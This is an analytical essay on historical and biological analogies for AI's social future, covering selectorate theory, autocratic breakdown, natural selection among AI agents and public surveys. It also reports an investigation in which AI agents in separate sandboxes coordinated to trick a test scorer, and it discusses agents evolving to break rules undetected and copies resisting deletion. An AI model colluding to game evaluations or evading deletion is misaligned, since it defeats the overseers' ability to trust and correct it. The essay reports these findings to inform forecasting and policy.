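Selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three co-authors set out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), explains more exactly why rulers need other people. The *selectorate*, of size S, is everyone with a formal say in choosing the leader. The *winning coalition*, of size W, is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in office. The leader keeps that support by giving the coalition more than a challenger could credibly offer.

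A stripped-down version shows the logic. Each year the leader collects revenue R and pays *g* to each coalition member. A challenger can promise defectors everything in the first year, or R/W each, but will then choose a new coalition, so each defector has only a W/S chance of a place in it. If people value next year's money at δ times this year's, they stay loyal when

*g*/(1 − δ) ≥ R/W + δ(W/S) × *g*/(1 − δ)

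The left side is the value of staying and the right side the value of defecting. The smallest share of revenue that will keep the coalition loyal is therefore

W*g*/R = (1 − δ)/(1 − δW/S)

If the discount factor δ is 0.9, a leader who needs the support of half the selectorate must give supporters about 18% of revenue, while one who needs 1,000 people out of 100,000 must give them about 10%. The smaller group accepts less because the leader could easily replace its members.

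If machines did the work of 900 of those 1,000 supporters, the leader's bill would stay at about 10%, because a challenger could concentrate the same bribe on the remaining 100. In this version, AI saves an established dictator very little money until W reaches zero and nobody is left to bribe. It has more effect where W starts out large. The full theory adds that leaders with large coalitions spend more on public services, because private rewards for so many people would cost too much. As a coalition shrinks, everyone outside it can therefore expect fewer public services.

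Geddes, Wright and Frantz, in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (2014), accept that the group a dictator depends on is central, but think its interests matter more than its size. Officers can restrain the ruler in one dictatorship and not in another, even if W/S is the same in both. They also point out that the theory cannot explain regime change, because it treats the sizes of the two groups as fixed. For AI, their criticism suggests that it matters which people the machines replace, since a ruler who automates the infantry but keeps his generals may still face a coup.

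### How autocracies have ended

Geddes and her co-authors identified 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. They define a regime by the rules that determine which group leaders come from, so it can outlast any one ruler. After Islamic extremists assassinated Anwar Sadat, for example, Hosni Mubarak took over from the same inner circle, and the Egyptian regime continued. The median regime lasted 14 years, while the median personalist regime, in which one man controls policy and appointments, lasted eight.

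Personalist regimes are the closest match for the despotic image, and they usually end by force. Geddes and colleagues find that coercion, such as a coup, uprising, insurgency or invasion, ended more than 80% of them, compared with just over 60% of dominant-party regimes. Personalist rulers also have more to fear from losing office, since 69% faced exile, prison or death afterward. If AI could reliably defeat coups and uprisings, it would block the ways most of these regimes have ended, which supports the argument from replaceable enforcers.

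Figures for individual rulers give the analogy less support. *Autocrats now more vulnerable to being ousted by revolt* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2014) reports that coups removed about half of the autocrats who lost power in the 1960s and 1970s, but under 10% in the most recent decade of its data. The share removed by revolt rose from 4% to 12% after the Cold War. Coups and revolts together account for perhaps a fifth of recent exits, and obedient machines would leave a ruler exposed to the other ways of losing power, including his own death. The true share due to coups and revolts is probably higher, because fear of them must prompt some resignations that look voluntary.

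Dictatorships have also become more durable. Democracy Digest, summarising work by Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright, puts their typical length at around ten years for 1946 to 2000 and nearly 25 years since. The increase coincided with the spread of digital tools, but also with the end of the Cold War and the decline of military regimes, which fail at about 13% a year. The comparison therefore cannot isolate the effect of technology. *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution*, which covers more than 2,000 regimes from 1789 to 2016, gives another reason for caution, as it finds that breakdowns have come in cycles rather than following a steady trend.

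In 2014, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz expected social media to make protests easier to organise and thought revolts might become more frequent. By 2020, writing with Wright, they had shifted their emphasis and were warning that digital technology strengthens autocracies. Both claims could be true, since governments may have bought surveillance tools because revolts had become a greater threat. But it was hard to tell from the technology alone whether protesters or governments would benefit more.

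### Facial recognition and unrest in China

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) provides the best direct evidence on AI and political control. The researchers combined 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats in China from 2014 to 2020 with records of almost three million government contracts. They identified 28,023 contracts between public security agencies and firms that make facial-recognition AI. One of these required a system that could cover at least 30 million people.

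They first asked whether unrest leads local police to buy AI. Comparing each prefecture with itself over time, they found that a one standard deviation increase in unrest preceded a 0.20 standard deviation increase in AI purchases the following quarter (a standard deviation measures how much a figure typically varies). Something else might have caused both, so they repeated the estimate using only the variation in unrest that weather could predict, and got 0.35 to 0.38. Those estimates depend somewhat on how an algorithm randomly splits the data. Over 100 splits, the median was 0.24, closer to the simple comparison.

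Testing whether the AI works is harder, because police buy it where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues therefore looked at what happens when the weather favours unrest, and compared places that had already bought a lot of AI with places that had bought little. In simplified form, they estimated

unrest = β₁(AI stock) + β₂(weather) + β₃(weather × AI stock)

with controls for place and quarter. With an average stock of AI, a one standard deviation increase in favourable weather raised unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. When the AI stock was one standard deviation higher, the increase was about 0.69, or a quarter smaller. This difference is statistically significant only at the 10% level in the baseline and one other version, and at the 5% level in the remaining two. AI bought by other public bodies had no clear effect, which makes it less likely that well-run local governments simply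 buy more technology and have less unrest. Surveillance cameras had no effect on their own, but AI and cameras together roughly halved the effect of the weather.

Police departments that bought AI also hired significantly fewer officers a year later, and more of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This is the closest these data come to showing AI replacing enforcers, although the desk officers could still refuse to cooperate. Buying AI for political control also appears to help the AI industry. Firms that won a first security contract after local unrest released about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of 49%.

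The study shows that AI can help an autocratic government suppress local unrest, but not that the government would otherwise have fallen. Beraja and colleagues say they do not think China's stability rests mainly on AI. A smaller crowd on a windy day is also little evidence of the loyalty of generals or party leaders, who are better placed to remove a ruler. Protest can still work under digital surveillance. The Carnegie Endowment has the impression that digital technology favours repression in many countries, but it also cites Sri Lanka, where protesters brought about a change of government.

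### Wittfogel and the politics of irrigation

The argument about AI resembles older arguments that infer a political regime from a technology. In its notes for an interview with Davidson, the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours says that democracies were able to flourish after the Industrial Revolution because nations needed educated and empowered citizens to stay competitive, and that artificial general intelligence will probably reverse this. But Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union were also industrial, so industrial technology can't have determined the regime by itself.

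Karl Wittfogel made the most famous argument of this kind in *Oriental Despotism* (1957). He held that farming in dry regions such as Egypt, Mesopotamia and northern China depended on canals and flood defences too large for villages to build, so only a state could assemble and direct the labour. The officials who did so also came to control taxation, the army and religion, and no independent nobility, church or city could resist them. Wittfogel, a former communist, applied the idea to the Soviet Union and communist China. Since large irrigation works could hardly explain despotism in Russia, he argued that the Mongols had brought despotic institutions there.

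Many historians and anthropologists rejected the causal claim. Robert McCormick Adams found that small, locally run irrigation came first in Mesopotamia, and that large works followed the rise of states. Edmund Leach argued in 1959 that the great reservoirs and canals of ancient Sri Lanka grew over many centuries and could be run without a central bureaucracy. Stephen Lansing later described how farmers on Bali used a quite different institution, a network of temples, to coordinate water across whole valleys.

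A version of the thesis has since regained support. *Irrigation and Autocracy* (2017), by Jeanet Bentzen, Nicolai Kaarsen and Asger Wingender, uses climate and geography to identify countries whose farming historically depended on irrigation. It estimates that these countries are about six points less democratic today on a 21-point scale. But it attributes the difference to landowners, who could monopolise water and good land and had the power to resist democracy, rather than to a state that directed the construction of irrigation works.

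So Wittfogel may have been partly right about where autocracy would appear but wrong about why. A forecast that AI will concentrate power could also be right for the wrong reasons. The power might go to private owners who never stage a coup, as in the feudal forecasts, and rules designed to restrain generals and presidents would not cover them.

### Rivals, builders and bad information

Critics of the despotic forecasts doubt that anyone could get so far ahead. Other states and firms will have AI too, and foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany after twelve years. Davidson and his co-authors reply that AI may soon speed up AI research, which could turn a small lead into a large one before competitors can respond. For now, the models that anyone can download are a few months behind the leading ones, which counts against this, though that estimate would not capture a secret or rapidly growing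 lead.

The objection is much stronger against a world ruler than against a national one. All 280 regimes in the data of Geddes and colleagues existed alongside foreign rivals, most of which had no wish to invade. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that a totalitarian world government, with no outside competitors, could last far longer than the totalitarian states of the twentieth century.

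Another doubt is that a ruler with an AI army still needs engineers, electricity and advanced chips, and the chips come from suppliers in several countries. Under selectorate theory, a handful of engineers could be more troublesome than a thousand officers. If the ruler needs five engineers and only six people have the skills, W/S is 5/6, and in the simplified model above he must hand over 40% of revenue instead of 10%. The usual answer is that AI will eventually do the engineers' work too. Those who worry about secret loyalties answer that the builders may seize power themselves. Either way, a would-be despot still depends on other people until AI can replace them.

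The last objection is that despots are badly informed. Ronald Wintrobe called this the dictator's dilemma in *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998). The more people fear a ruler, the less they tell him, so he can't know how much support he has. Enthusiasts for surveillance reply that AI can observe what people do without asking them. But Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright note that citizens who assume they are being monitored change their behaviour. This helps the ruler control them, but it also makes his data a less reliable guide to what they think. Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argued in *Spirals of Delusion* (2022) that AI could make the problem worse by feeding a government's own assumptions back to it.

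Bad information gives us more reason to expect that a government will rule badly than that it will fall soon. Local officials exaggerated harvests during China's Great Leap Forward, and the famine that followed killed tens of millions of people, but Mao remained in power until he died in 1976.

### The mechanism without the image

If AI can do the work of enforcers and obeys a small group, fewer people can stop that group by refusing its orders. A forecaster could reach this conclusion without having heard of Orwell, Stalin or the *Terminator* films, and it applies equally to a president, a general or the head of a company. The history of coups and uprisings supports the idea that refusal and resistance matter, and the Chinese data offer modest evidence that AI can weaken resistance from below. But this evidence doesn't show how likely AI is to meet either condition.

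The mechanism gives no reason to expect the single ideology, constant terror or rule over the whole world that the despotic image adds. It also doesn't imply permanence, since rulers die and successors quarrel, unless the AI itself keeps enforcing a dead ruler's wishes. Even a stronger ruler doesn't always mean a more stable regime. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2018), in *Why Dictatorships Fall*, find that concentrating power in one person makes military-led regimes last longer but party-led ones end sooner.

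The record of human dictators offers hardly any guidance about an AI that rules in its own right, because an AI doesn't grow old or need a safe country to flee to. That forecast depends instead on whether such a system would have harmful goals and the ability to pursue them against human resistance, and calling it a despot doesn't help answer either question.

The despotic image may also lead forecasters to watch for a coup when absolute rule could begin another way. According to Al Majalla's *Paths to Power*, a review of a book by Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 45% of the autocratic regimes they studied began with a coup. Some of the others began when elected parties changed the rules to prevent further free elections. A government that took this route with AI could win a vote and then put loyal AI systems in charge of the police and the tax office one contract at a time, without staging a coup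 that people could resist.

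## The ecosystem analogy: many AI systems competing and adapting

People who call a future with AI an "ecosystem" usually mean that nobody is in charge, unlike in feudal or despotic forecasts. Many AI systems compete, adapt and depend on one another, and society takes whatever shape results. The idea is almost as old as the theory of evolution. *The Selfish Machine*, by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich, recounts that the novelist Samuel Butler predicted in 1863 that people would one day be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. Most later versions don't specify what place people will have, so two forecasters can agree that AI will form an ecosystem and still disagree about whether people will control the AI systems or fall victim to them.

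### Three meanings of one word

In business writing, an ecosystem is a network of companies. Moore (1993), in *Predators and prey*, urged managers to see a company as part of a "business ecosystem" that crosses several industries, in which firms cooperate and compete as they "co-evolve" around an innovation. AI already has such an ecosystem, made up of chip makers, data centres, model developers and the firms that build on their models. But its members are companies, so someone who uses the word this way isn't predicting how AI systems will behave. A business ecosystem can also depend heavily on one dominant firm, which makes it compatible with the feudal forecasts.

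Other writers use the analogy to describe a population of AI agents under natural selection. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) predicts that people will build "an ecosystem of competing AIs" that may be difficult to control in the long run. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks gives the fullest version of the argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He argues that traits that get an agent copied become common, whether or not anybody wanted them.

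Optimists use the ecosystem analogy to mean a balanced order in which many agents watch and restrain one another so that none can dominate. The science fiction writer David Brin proposed something close to this in *Wired* in 2023, arguing that AIs with separate identities could hold each other accountable.

Stanisław Lem's novel *The Invincible* (1964) is a fictional version of the selection story. A spaceship's crew lands on a planet where abandoned machines have been evolving for millions of years. Tiny, simple robots have outlasted larger and cleverer machines by gathering into clouds when threatened and wiping the memory of whatever attacks them. Nobody designed these robots, and nobody commands them. Someone who bases a forecast on the novel won't expect AI systems to have a central ruler, or even much intelligence. But Lem's machines evolved without customers, engineers or regulators,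 which may matter more to the outcome than anything else in the book.

### What natural selection requires

The biologist Richard Lewontin gave three conditions for natural selection: individuals must vary, they must resemble the ones they come from, and some variants must spread more than others. Hendrycks argues that AI systems will meet all three. This seems right in a minimal sense, though each condition looks different when people train, copy and withdraw the systems.

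AI systems vary in their training, instructions and tools. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* describes each new model as adding fuel for natural selection. But copies of one model are identical until someone changes them, so a million copies vary much less than a million foxes. New versions also come largely from engineers, who change many things at once because they expect an improvement, whereas mutations arise whether or not they help.

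Inheritance is exact when someone copies a model but looser when a company trains a successor from scratch, although Hendrycks points out that developers reuse successful designs and data. Boudry and Friederich object that developers also borrow from one another's lineages, which mixes the lines of descent and leaves less for natural selection to act on. But selection can continue despite borrowing. For example, bacteria pass genes for antibiotic resistance to one another, which makes resistance spread faster.

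Unequal copying is the easiest condition to meet, since people run some models far more than others and withdraw the ones they no longer want. The comparison with wild nature is also weakest here, because somebody usually chooses which models to keep running.

Hendrycks's own example is the web browser. Chrome attracted users with features such as tabs and pop-up blockers, while Internet Explorer lost users as it became slow and insecure. Microsoft issued the final version of Internet Explorer in 2022 and now builds its browser on the same technology as Chrome. Selection mostly favoured what users wanted, but Internet Explorer also benefited for years from Microsoft's refusal to let users remove it, which served Microsoft. All three of Lewontin's conditions held throughout, so a forecaster can't use them to predict which kind of trait will win.

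They do allow a calculation of how fast a trait could spread. Let *p* be the share of agents that have the trait, and let *s* be its growth advantage, meaning the difference per generation between the growth rates of agents with and without it. Then

d*p*/d*t* = *sp*(1 − *p*)

and the odds *p*/(1 − *p*) grow by a factor of e^*s* each generation. To go from 1% to 50% of the population, the odds must rise from 1/99 to 1, which takes

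*t* = ln(99)/*s*

generations. If *s* is 0.1, that is about 46 generations, and another 46 take the trait to 99%. A modest advantage can therefore transform a population, but the calendar time depends on what counts as a generation. If it means a major model release every six months, 46 generations take 23 years. If agents rewrite their successors' instructions every hour, they take less than two days. Hendrycks emphasises the fast end, with millions or billions of AI generations in a human lifetime.

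### Who sets the advantage

The calculation assumes a value for *s*, but the argument depends on what determines that value. Hendrycks expects selection to favour selfish agents, meaning agents that spread their own information at others' expense, whether or not they intend to. He compares an agent told never to break the law with one told not to get caught breaking it. The second agent has more options, so it will tend to make more money, and companies will adopt more agents like it.

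Customers and regulators can change that. Suppose, with invented numbers, that cutting corners gives an agent a growth advantage of 0.10, but that people withdraw agents they catch doing it, which would cost the trait 0.15 if they caught every case. If they catch a share *d* of cases, then

*s* = 0.10 − 0.15*d*

If they catch every case, *s* is −0.05, and the trait's odds halve about every 14 generations. If they catch half, *s* is 0.025, and the trait still spreads but takes about 184 generations to go from 1% to 50%. The trait stops spreading once they catch two-thirds of cases.

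When people set *s* in this way, domestication is a better comparison than life in the wild. Boudry and Friederich argue that breeders can select ruthlessly, letting only the "fittest" reproduce, and still end up with docile animals because they reward docility. They note that people and their livestock make up more than 96% of the mass of all mammals. Cattle became numerous by being useful to farmers, without having to dominate anyone. A biologist can call cattle genes "selfish" because they spread, but that doesn't mean cattle behave selfishly.

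Hendrycks argues that people who seem to be in control often have to choose whatever keeps them competitive, so a company that breeds unselfish agents may lose to one that doesn't. On this view, nearly all commercial AI development already proceeds by natural selection. As evidence that competition erodes safety, he cites the move from programs such as IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, whose rules people could inspect, to neural networks that perform better but nobody fully understands.

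That history does suggest that developers will give up transparency for performance. His reply is also a good argument against the hope that one careful company could protect everyone. It is weaker against a regulator whose rules bind every company in the market, because no competitor can gain by ignoring them, at least within that regulator's borders. And if every choice made under competition counts as natural selection, calling something natural selection no longer gives us a reason to expect selfishness, and we would still have to find out what the competition rewards.

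Domestication isn't automatically reassuring either. An advertising company could breed AI to be hard to stop using. Breeding can also produce unintended traits, as when people bred bulldogs for flat faces and got dogs that struggle to breathe.

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar side effect in AI agents. In each of 25 rounds, the researchers gave 20 agents the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). All the agents ran on the same language model and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before its task. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. One market fined agents 500 for a wrong answer. The other had no fine but charged one unit for every token (a word or part of one) the agent wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers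 replaced it with a new one, whose prompt was a rewritten copy of the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors. The agents didn't know the payment rule and got no feedback, so they could not have been scheming.

Over ten runs of each market, average accuracy rose from 37% to 94% where mistakes cost money. Where tokens cost money, it fell from 37% to 10%, even though agents weren't rewarded for wrong answers. Models are more likely to get a sum right when they write out their working, so selecting for brevity also selected against accuracy. In a control where the researchers removed agents at random, accuracy went from 38% to 67%. That change wasn't statistically significant, but it suggests that rewriting prompts may improve accuracy by itself, which could explain part of the rise to 94% but not the fall to 10%.

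A real customer would quickly stop using a service that got nine sums in ten wrong. The result is more worrying for qualities that customers can't easily check, such as whether an agent is honest when nobody is looking. The experiment doesn't show how often such qualities will suffer. It used small populations, one model and one kind of task, and the agents never dealt with each other, so we can infer little from it about what millions of agents that trade and talk would do.

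Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's *Evolvable AI* (April 2026) distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments without that control. An ecosystem scenario resembles domestic animals going feral, when they escape and breed on their own. Boudry and Friederich agree that superintelligent AIs reproducing without supervision could be a grave danger, but in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry says this is further away than Müller and his co-authors suggest. Their *Reply to Boudry* (2026) invokes the precautionary principle, which holds that where damage could be serious or irreversible, a lack of certainty is no reason to put off cost-effective prevention. The principle is a reason to act early, but it doesn't make the feral scenario more probable.

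Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, object that the distinction will be hard to use in regulation until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. These could be set for the share of new copies that start running without a person's decision, or for how long an unwanted copy survives once people try to delete it. Forecasters could use the same measures to see whether AI was moving from the farm towards the wild.

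### Ecosystems need not balance

Müller and his co-authors use "ecosystem" to describe a future they fear, but other people associate the word with a system that regulates itself, like a pond. Ecologists have long doubted that nature generally tends towards balance. Brown tree snakes reached Guam around the end of the Second World War and wiped out most of the island's native forest birds. The cod population off Newfoundland collapsed by the early 1990s after decades of heavy fishing and has never returned to its former size. The comparison with ecosystems therefore doesn't support the prediction that AI agents will keep one another in check, and anyone who makes that prediction needs a separate argument for it.

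Having more agents may not help. In 1972 the ecologist Robert May studied model ecosystems with *S* species, in which any two species interact with probability *C* and typical strength σ. Each species, left alone, would return to its equilibrium at a rate of 1. If *S* is large and the interactions are random, the whole system is almost certainly stable when

σ√(*SC*) < 1

and almost certainly unstable when the left side is greater than 1. With σ = 0.2 and *C* = 0.5, the limit is 50 species. Adding species beyond that makes the system less stable, unless they interact more rarely or more weakly. Real ecosystems aren't random, and much later research has looked for the structures that hold them together. If the result carries over to AI agents, which is an inference, their stability would also depend on how they are connected, and sheer numbers would be no protection.

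Mutual restraint also requires agents that can detect misconduct and have some reason to stop it, but agents may prefer to cooperate with the offender. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an August 2026 investigation by Redwood Research and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The investigation found that OpenAI agents in separate sandboxes had coordinated for days that July to trick a test's scorer. Agents can therefore act jointly, though the episode was too short to be evidence of a lasting order among them.

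Competition can also destroy the variety that mutual restraint depends on. In eight of the ten runs where Pilgrim and colleagues charged for tokens, all 20 final agents descended from a single founder. Their prompts still differed, but related agents may share blind spots. If one lineage took over a real market this way, the result could look more like a single ruling system than an ecosystem.

### Competition under law

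People can make the opposite mistake and picture a market as a jungle. When a fox eats a rabbit, the rabbit loses everything, but a company that loses a customer loses only some income. If it goes bankrupt, creditors divide what is left and the staff look for other jobs. Most dealings between companies are trades that both sides expect to gain from, and courts enforce the terms. Competition authorities, which have no equivalent in nature, can also stop a winner from buying up its remaining rivals.

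Boudry and Friederich use aviation and nuclear energy to examine whether market competition accidentally produces dangerous traits. Airlines compete hard on price, yet flying has become much safer over the decades. Regulators ground unsafe aircraft, investigators publish the causes of crashes, and passengers avoid airlines they distrust. In the earlier calculation's terms, *d* is high and an unsafe airline faces heavy penalties when caught.

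AI may be harder to police than aviation. A plane crash is obvious, but an agent that slightly misleads thousands of customers may go unnoticed. Agents can also act faster than inspectors. As people hand over more decisions to save money, they may become less able to correct mistakes, and they could lose their influence without any takeover. The law is therefore a good reason not to expect predation among AI agents, but only as long as someone can enforce it.

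### Describing the interactions directly

A forecaster can describe what AI systems will do, and for whom, without comparing them to an ecosystem. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler objected that studies of very advanced AI had pictured it as a mind pursuing its own goals. He proposed looking at how people produce AI systems, through research and development, and at what the systems do, which is mostly perform tasks as a service. A translation service and a chip-design service can both be better than any human expert without competing for territory. On this account, the systems that spread are the ones developers build and customers use, and automation can advance step by step until it is nearly complete.

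In *Reframing Superintelligence: LLMs + 4 years*, Drexler assessed his own forecast and thought that his abstract model fitted reality quite well, although language models had "diverged far from anything I'd anticipated". His favourable verdict on his own work deserves some caution, particularly because the part that held up is the abstract part. The services model also fits less neatly once companies sell agents that pursue a goal over many steps and delegate work to other agents.

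*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, gives the example of two people's AI assistants trying to book the same holiday accommodation for the same date. One assistant gives way in exchange for virtual currency, which it later spends on a request its user cares about more. The researchers classify economies of such agents by whether somebody designed them or they simply grew, and by how *permeable* they are, meaning how easily events inside them affect the human economy and vice versa. They think that, without a change of course, a vast and probably permeable agent economy will emerge by accident.

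They call all of these "sandbox economies", a metaphor with its own bias because it implies containment. They partly concede this, saying that a fully permeable economy that nobody designed would in practice be AI agents taking part in the existing economy, and that a fully sealed one would be useless.

Their forecasts specify how harm would happen, so they depend very little on the metaphor. High-speed trading programs are thought to have caused the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden, severe fall in the stock market. If agents negotiate at similar speeds in a permeable economy, a crash like that could spread to ordinary businesses before anyone could intervene. A separate currency for agents might slow the spread. Someone could check this by measuring whether losses in agent markets stay there, which is much easier than checking whether AI has become an ecosystem. The researchers also explain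 that the accidental version is likely because permeability results from many people's choices and no single actor controls it.

Preliminary studies suggest that more capable assistants negotiate better deals for their users, and agents that negotiate constantly could turn small advantages into large ones. Tomašev and colleagues therefore consider giving every user the same budget of virtual currency and auctioning shared resources such as computing power, an idea from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. The auction would be fair in Dworkin's sense if nobody preferred another person's purchases and leftover currency to their own. But Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that a better agent may bid more cleverly with the same budget, and that people without agents would be left out unless someone made other arrangements.

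## Interviews and surveys: what people draw on when they picture AI's future

The feudal, despotic and ecosystem forecasts come mostly from writers and researchers who chose a comparison and argued for it. Interviews and surveys give some idea of what other people draw on. Much of what they can picture comes from films, but most people in the best interview study did not expect the films to come true. People hardly ever mention lords, despots or ecosystems in their answers, perhaps because researchers have rarely asked about them.

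### What people can picture

In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 undergraduates aged 19 to 23 in Budapest, asking separately what they could imagine and what they expected. They interviewed half the students between October 2021 and April 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and the other half between October 2024 and February 2025. None of the students was working in IT or taking a degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Only 15 said they liked science fiction.

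The interviewers asked each student to imagine a very bad and a very good long-term future involving robots and AI, ignoring how likely these were. Fifty of the 60 brought up science fiction unprompted during the interview. Eight said it had not influenced them, but seven of them brought it up anyway. Those seven may have been right, since someone can mention *The Matrix* to illustrate an idea they got elsewhere. But people can also pick up a film's plot without seeing it, and one student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it".

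The students found it easy to describe bad futures. About a third used a film as shorthand, including one who answered "Like the Matrix!" without elaborating. Others described uprisings, machine dictatorships, or people with nothing useful left to do. One student began with cities in flames and a war against robots, then added that the robots might rule as a kind of dictatorship while people lived in smaller civilisations. He thought this came from a film but couldn't name it.

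Students' descriptions of good futures were mostly short and vague. They hoped for better hospitals and schools, or for robots that would cook and wash the dishes, and the most common theme was that life would be easier. Only a few mentioned hopeful science fiction. One film they named was *Elysium*, in which the rich live on a space station with machines that can cure any disease, while everyone else is stuck on a ruined Earth. The film is encouraging only if a viewer focuses on the medicine and ignores the inequality.

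Vicsek and Pinter use the term *AI futures imagination gap* for people's ability to describe bad futures in much more detail than good ones. They attribute the gap to a shortage of good templates rather than a lack of will. The bad futures also often changed who ruled whom, whereas the good ones mostly kept society as it is and added appliances. This difference in content matters as much as the difference in detail when people forecast what form society will take. Someone could have a clear picture of a machine dictatorship and no picture of how a well-run society with AI would share power. If they then leave the second possibility out of a forecast, the forecast is distorted.

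American survey data suggest that people lack images of pleasant societies with AI, rather than images of pleasant machines. *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (Nader, Toprac and colleagues, 2022) reports a spring 2020 survey of 1,222 people, in which more associated AI in entertainment with helpful robots (647) than with killer robots (527). But people can like a helpful robot such as R2-D2 without learning anything about who should own robots or make the laws.

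It is less clear that films cause the gap. More than half of the students found the bad future easier to talk about, and one explained that there is more drama in it. A bad future would have more drama even if there were no films, and Samuel Butler imagined machines ruling over people as early as 1863. Vicsek and Pinter had no comparison group that grew up without films like *The Terminator*. Their interviewers also asked about "robots and artificial intelligence", and the word "robot" may have brought robot films to mind. Students might have mentioned fewer films if asked who would own the data centres, but nobody has tried this.

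Researchers also disagree about which stories are missing. *Expert views about missing AI narratives* raised the possibility of an "AI story crisis". Vicsek and Pinter read the paper as a call for more realistic stories, but they would prefer more ambitious ones. They suggest that groups start from a future they want and work out how to reach it.

### What people expect

Most of the students did not expect the futures they had just described. Only two called science fiction highly realistic, and six called it entirely unrealistic. They typically thought that films take a real problem and exaggerate it enormously. Some students expected a milder version of the problem, such as people depending too much on machines. Many placed the film's version in the distant future, typically 100 to 200 years away. They thought the modest, convenient futures were much more achievable.

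Counting each mention of *The Terminator* as a prediction would have badly misrepresented what these students expected, which matters to anyone who worries that stories distort forecasts. One student said that *The Matrix* and *Blade Runner* were her first thoughts, but that on reflection she didn't think things would turn out that way.

The films may still have influenced what students expected. Someone who starts by imagining a robot uprising and then tones it down might make a different forecast from someone who never imagined one. The interviews can't show whether this happened, because every student had grown up around the same stories. The interviews also didn't include probabilities, so they can't show whether a student who thought an uprising "unlikely" was too worried or too relaxed.

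Assuming that disasters are a century or two away could be a mistake. Vicsek and Pinter suggest that people may dismiss a real concern because it resembles the plot of a film. A participant in *Centering Public Perceptions on Translating AI Into Clinical Practice*, a study of AI in medicine, had first encountered AI in Arnold Schwarzenegger's films, which made it seem like "a fantasy world". If this impression is common, science fiction could make people expect too little change from AI. It could also have made some people too optimistic. A few of the Budapest students found the films so relentlessly negative that they became more favourable to AI in reaction.

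ChatGPT gave students experience of AI to draw on as well as films. In the first round, films were often their main source, and many had used nothing more advanced than Siri, which they didn't consider real AI. By the second round, many had used ChatGPT or the image generator Midjourney. Students now relied less on films and talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair automated decisions. In the first round, they had often assumed that machines wouldn't match human creativity in the foreseeable future, but that assumption had largely disappeared by the second. Some thought chatbots made the films more believable, while others thought using AI had shown them how exaggerated the films were.

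The two rounds involved different students, and a lot of AI news came out between them, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of using ChatGPT. Personal experience can bias forecasts too. Someone who extrapolates from a chatbot will probably picture a better chatbot, and Vicsek and Pinter found that futures based on current AI often looked much like the present. The participants were 60 educated young people from one city, so figures such as "50 out of 60" can't be generalized to the public.

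### The comparisons people choose

In a much larger study, *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked 12,933 Americans for their own metaphors for AI. They recruited participants online, about 1,000 a month for 12 months between May 2023 and August 2024. They describe the sample as nationally representative, but people aged 65 or over made up only 2.7% of participants in the first month, far below their share of American adults.

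Each participant completed the sentence "AI is like…" and gave a reason. Cheng and colleagues removed answers that looked as if ChatGPT had written them, which left 11,790 metaphors. They converted each metaphor into a list of numbers representing its meaning, used a program to sort similar ones into 50 groups, and merged those by hand into 20. For example, the "synthesizer" group included both a chef combining ingredients and someone stringing ideas together. About one metaphor in ten fitted none of the 20 groups.

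People most often compared AI to a tool or a brain (10% each), a search engine (9%), an assistant or a robot (8% each), or a computer (7%). Only 1% compared it to a god, and 0.5% to a thief.

None of the 20 groups describes a social order. The closest are "future shaper" (5%), which includes the industrial revolution and a runaway train, and "lifeform" (2%). Cheng and colleagues' description of "lifeform" mentions ecosystems, but most of the examples they print are single plants, such as a bonsai tree that needs pruning. Elsewhere, one participant compared AI to a jungle with many forms of life, mainly to convey how vast it is. Another predicted that AI would become "our overlord" and then not need us at all. This is close to the "permanent underclass" forecast, but the participant was comparing AI to the Antichrist, not to a social order.

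Americans may sometimes think of AI in terms of lords or despots, even if the survey didn't show it. The question was "What is the best metaphor for how AI works?", and "feudalism" would be a strange answer. A few answers, either within the 20 groups or among those that fitted none, could also have compared AI to a social order. Cheng and colleagues have published their data, so someone could search it for words such as "king", "master" and "owner".

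The question also affects how often people mention fiction. *Scary Robots*, by Cave, Coughlan and Dihal (2019), reports a survey of 1,078 people in Britain, 622 of whom wrote how they would describe AI to a friend. A quarter mentioned robots, but only 14 people, about 2%, mentioned fiction. In Budapest, interviewers asked students to describe a terrible future and spent part of the interview on science fiction, and most students mentioned it. The two groups also differ, but people probably use films more to picture disasters than to explain what AI is.

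Over the period, Americans increasingly compared AI to friends, teachers and assistants, and less often to computers and search engines. The share of metaphors that treated AI as human-like rose by 34%. Automated scoring of the words people used suggested that they also came to see AI as warmer (up 41%) but slightly less competent (down 8%). A friend or an assistant has a relationship with one person, and the comparison leaves out the company that runs the AI. If people carry this picture over to the future, which the survey didn't test, they may overlook the owners, who matter most in the feudal forecasts.

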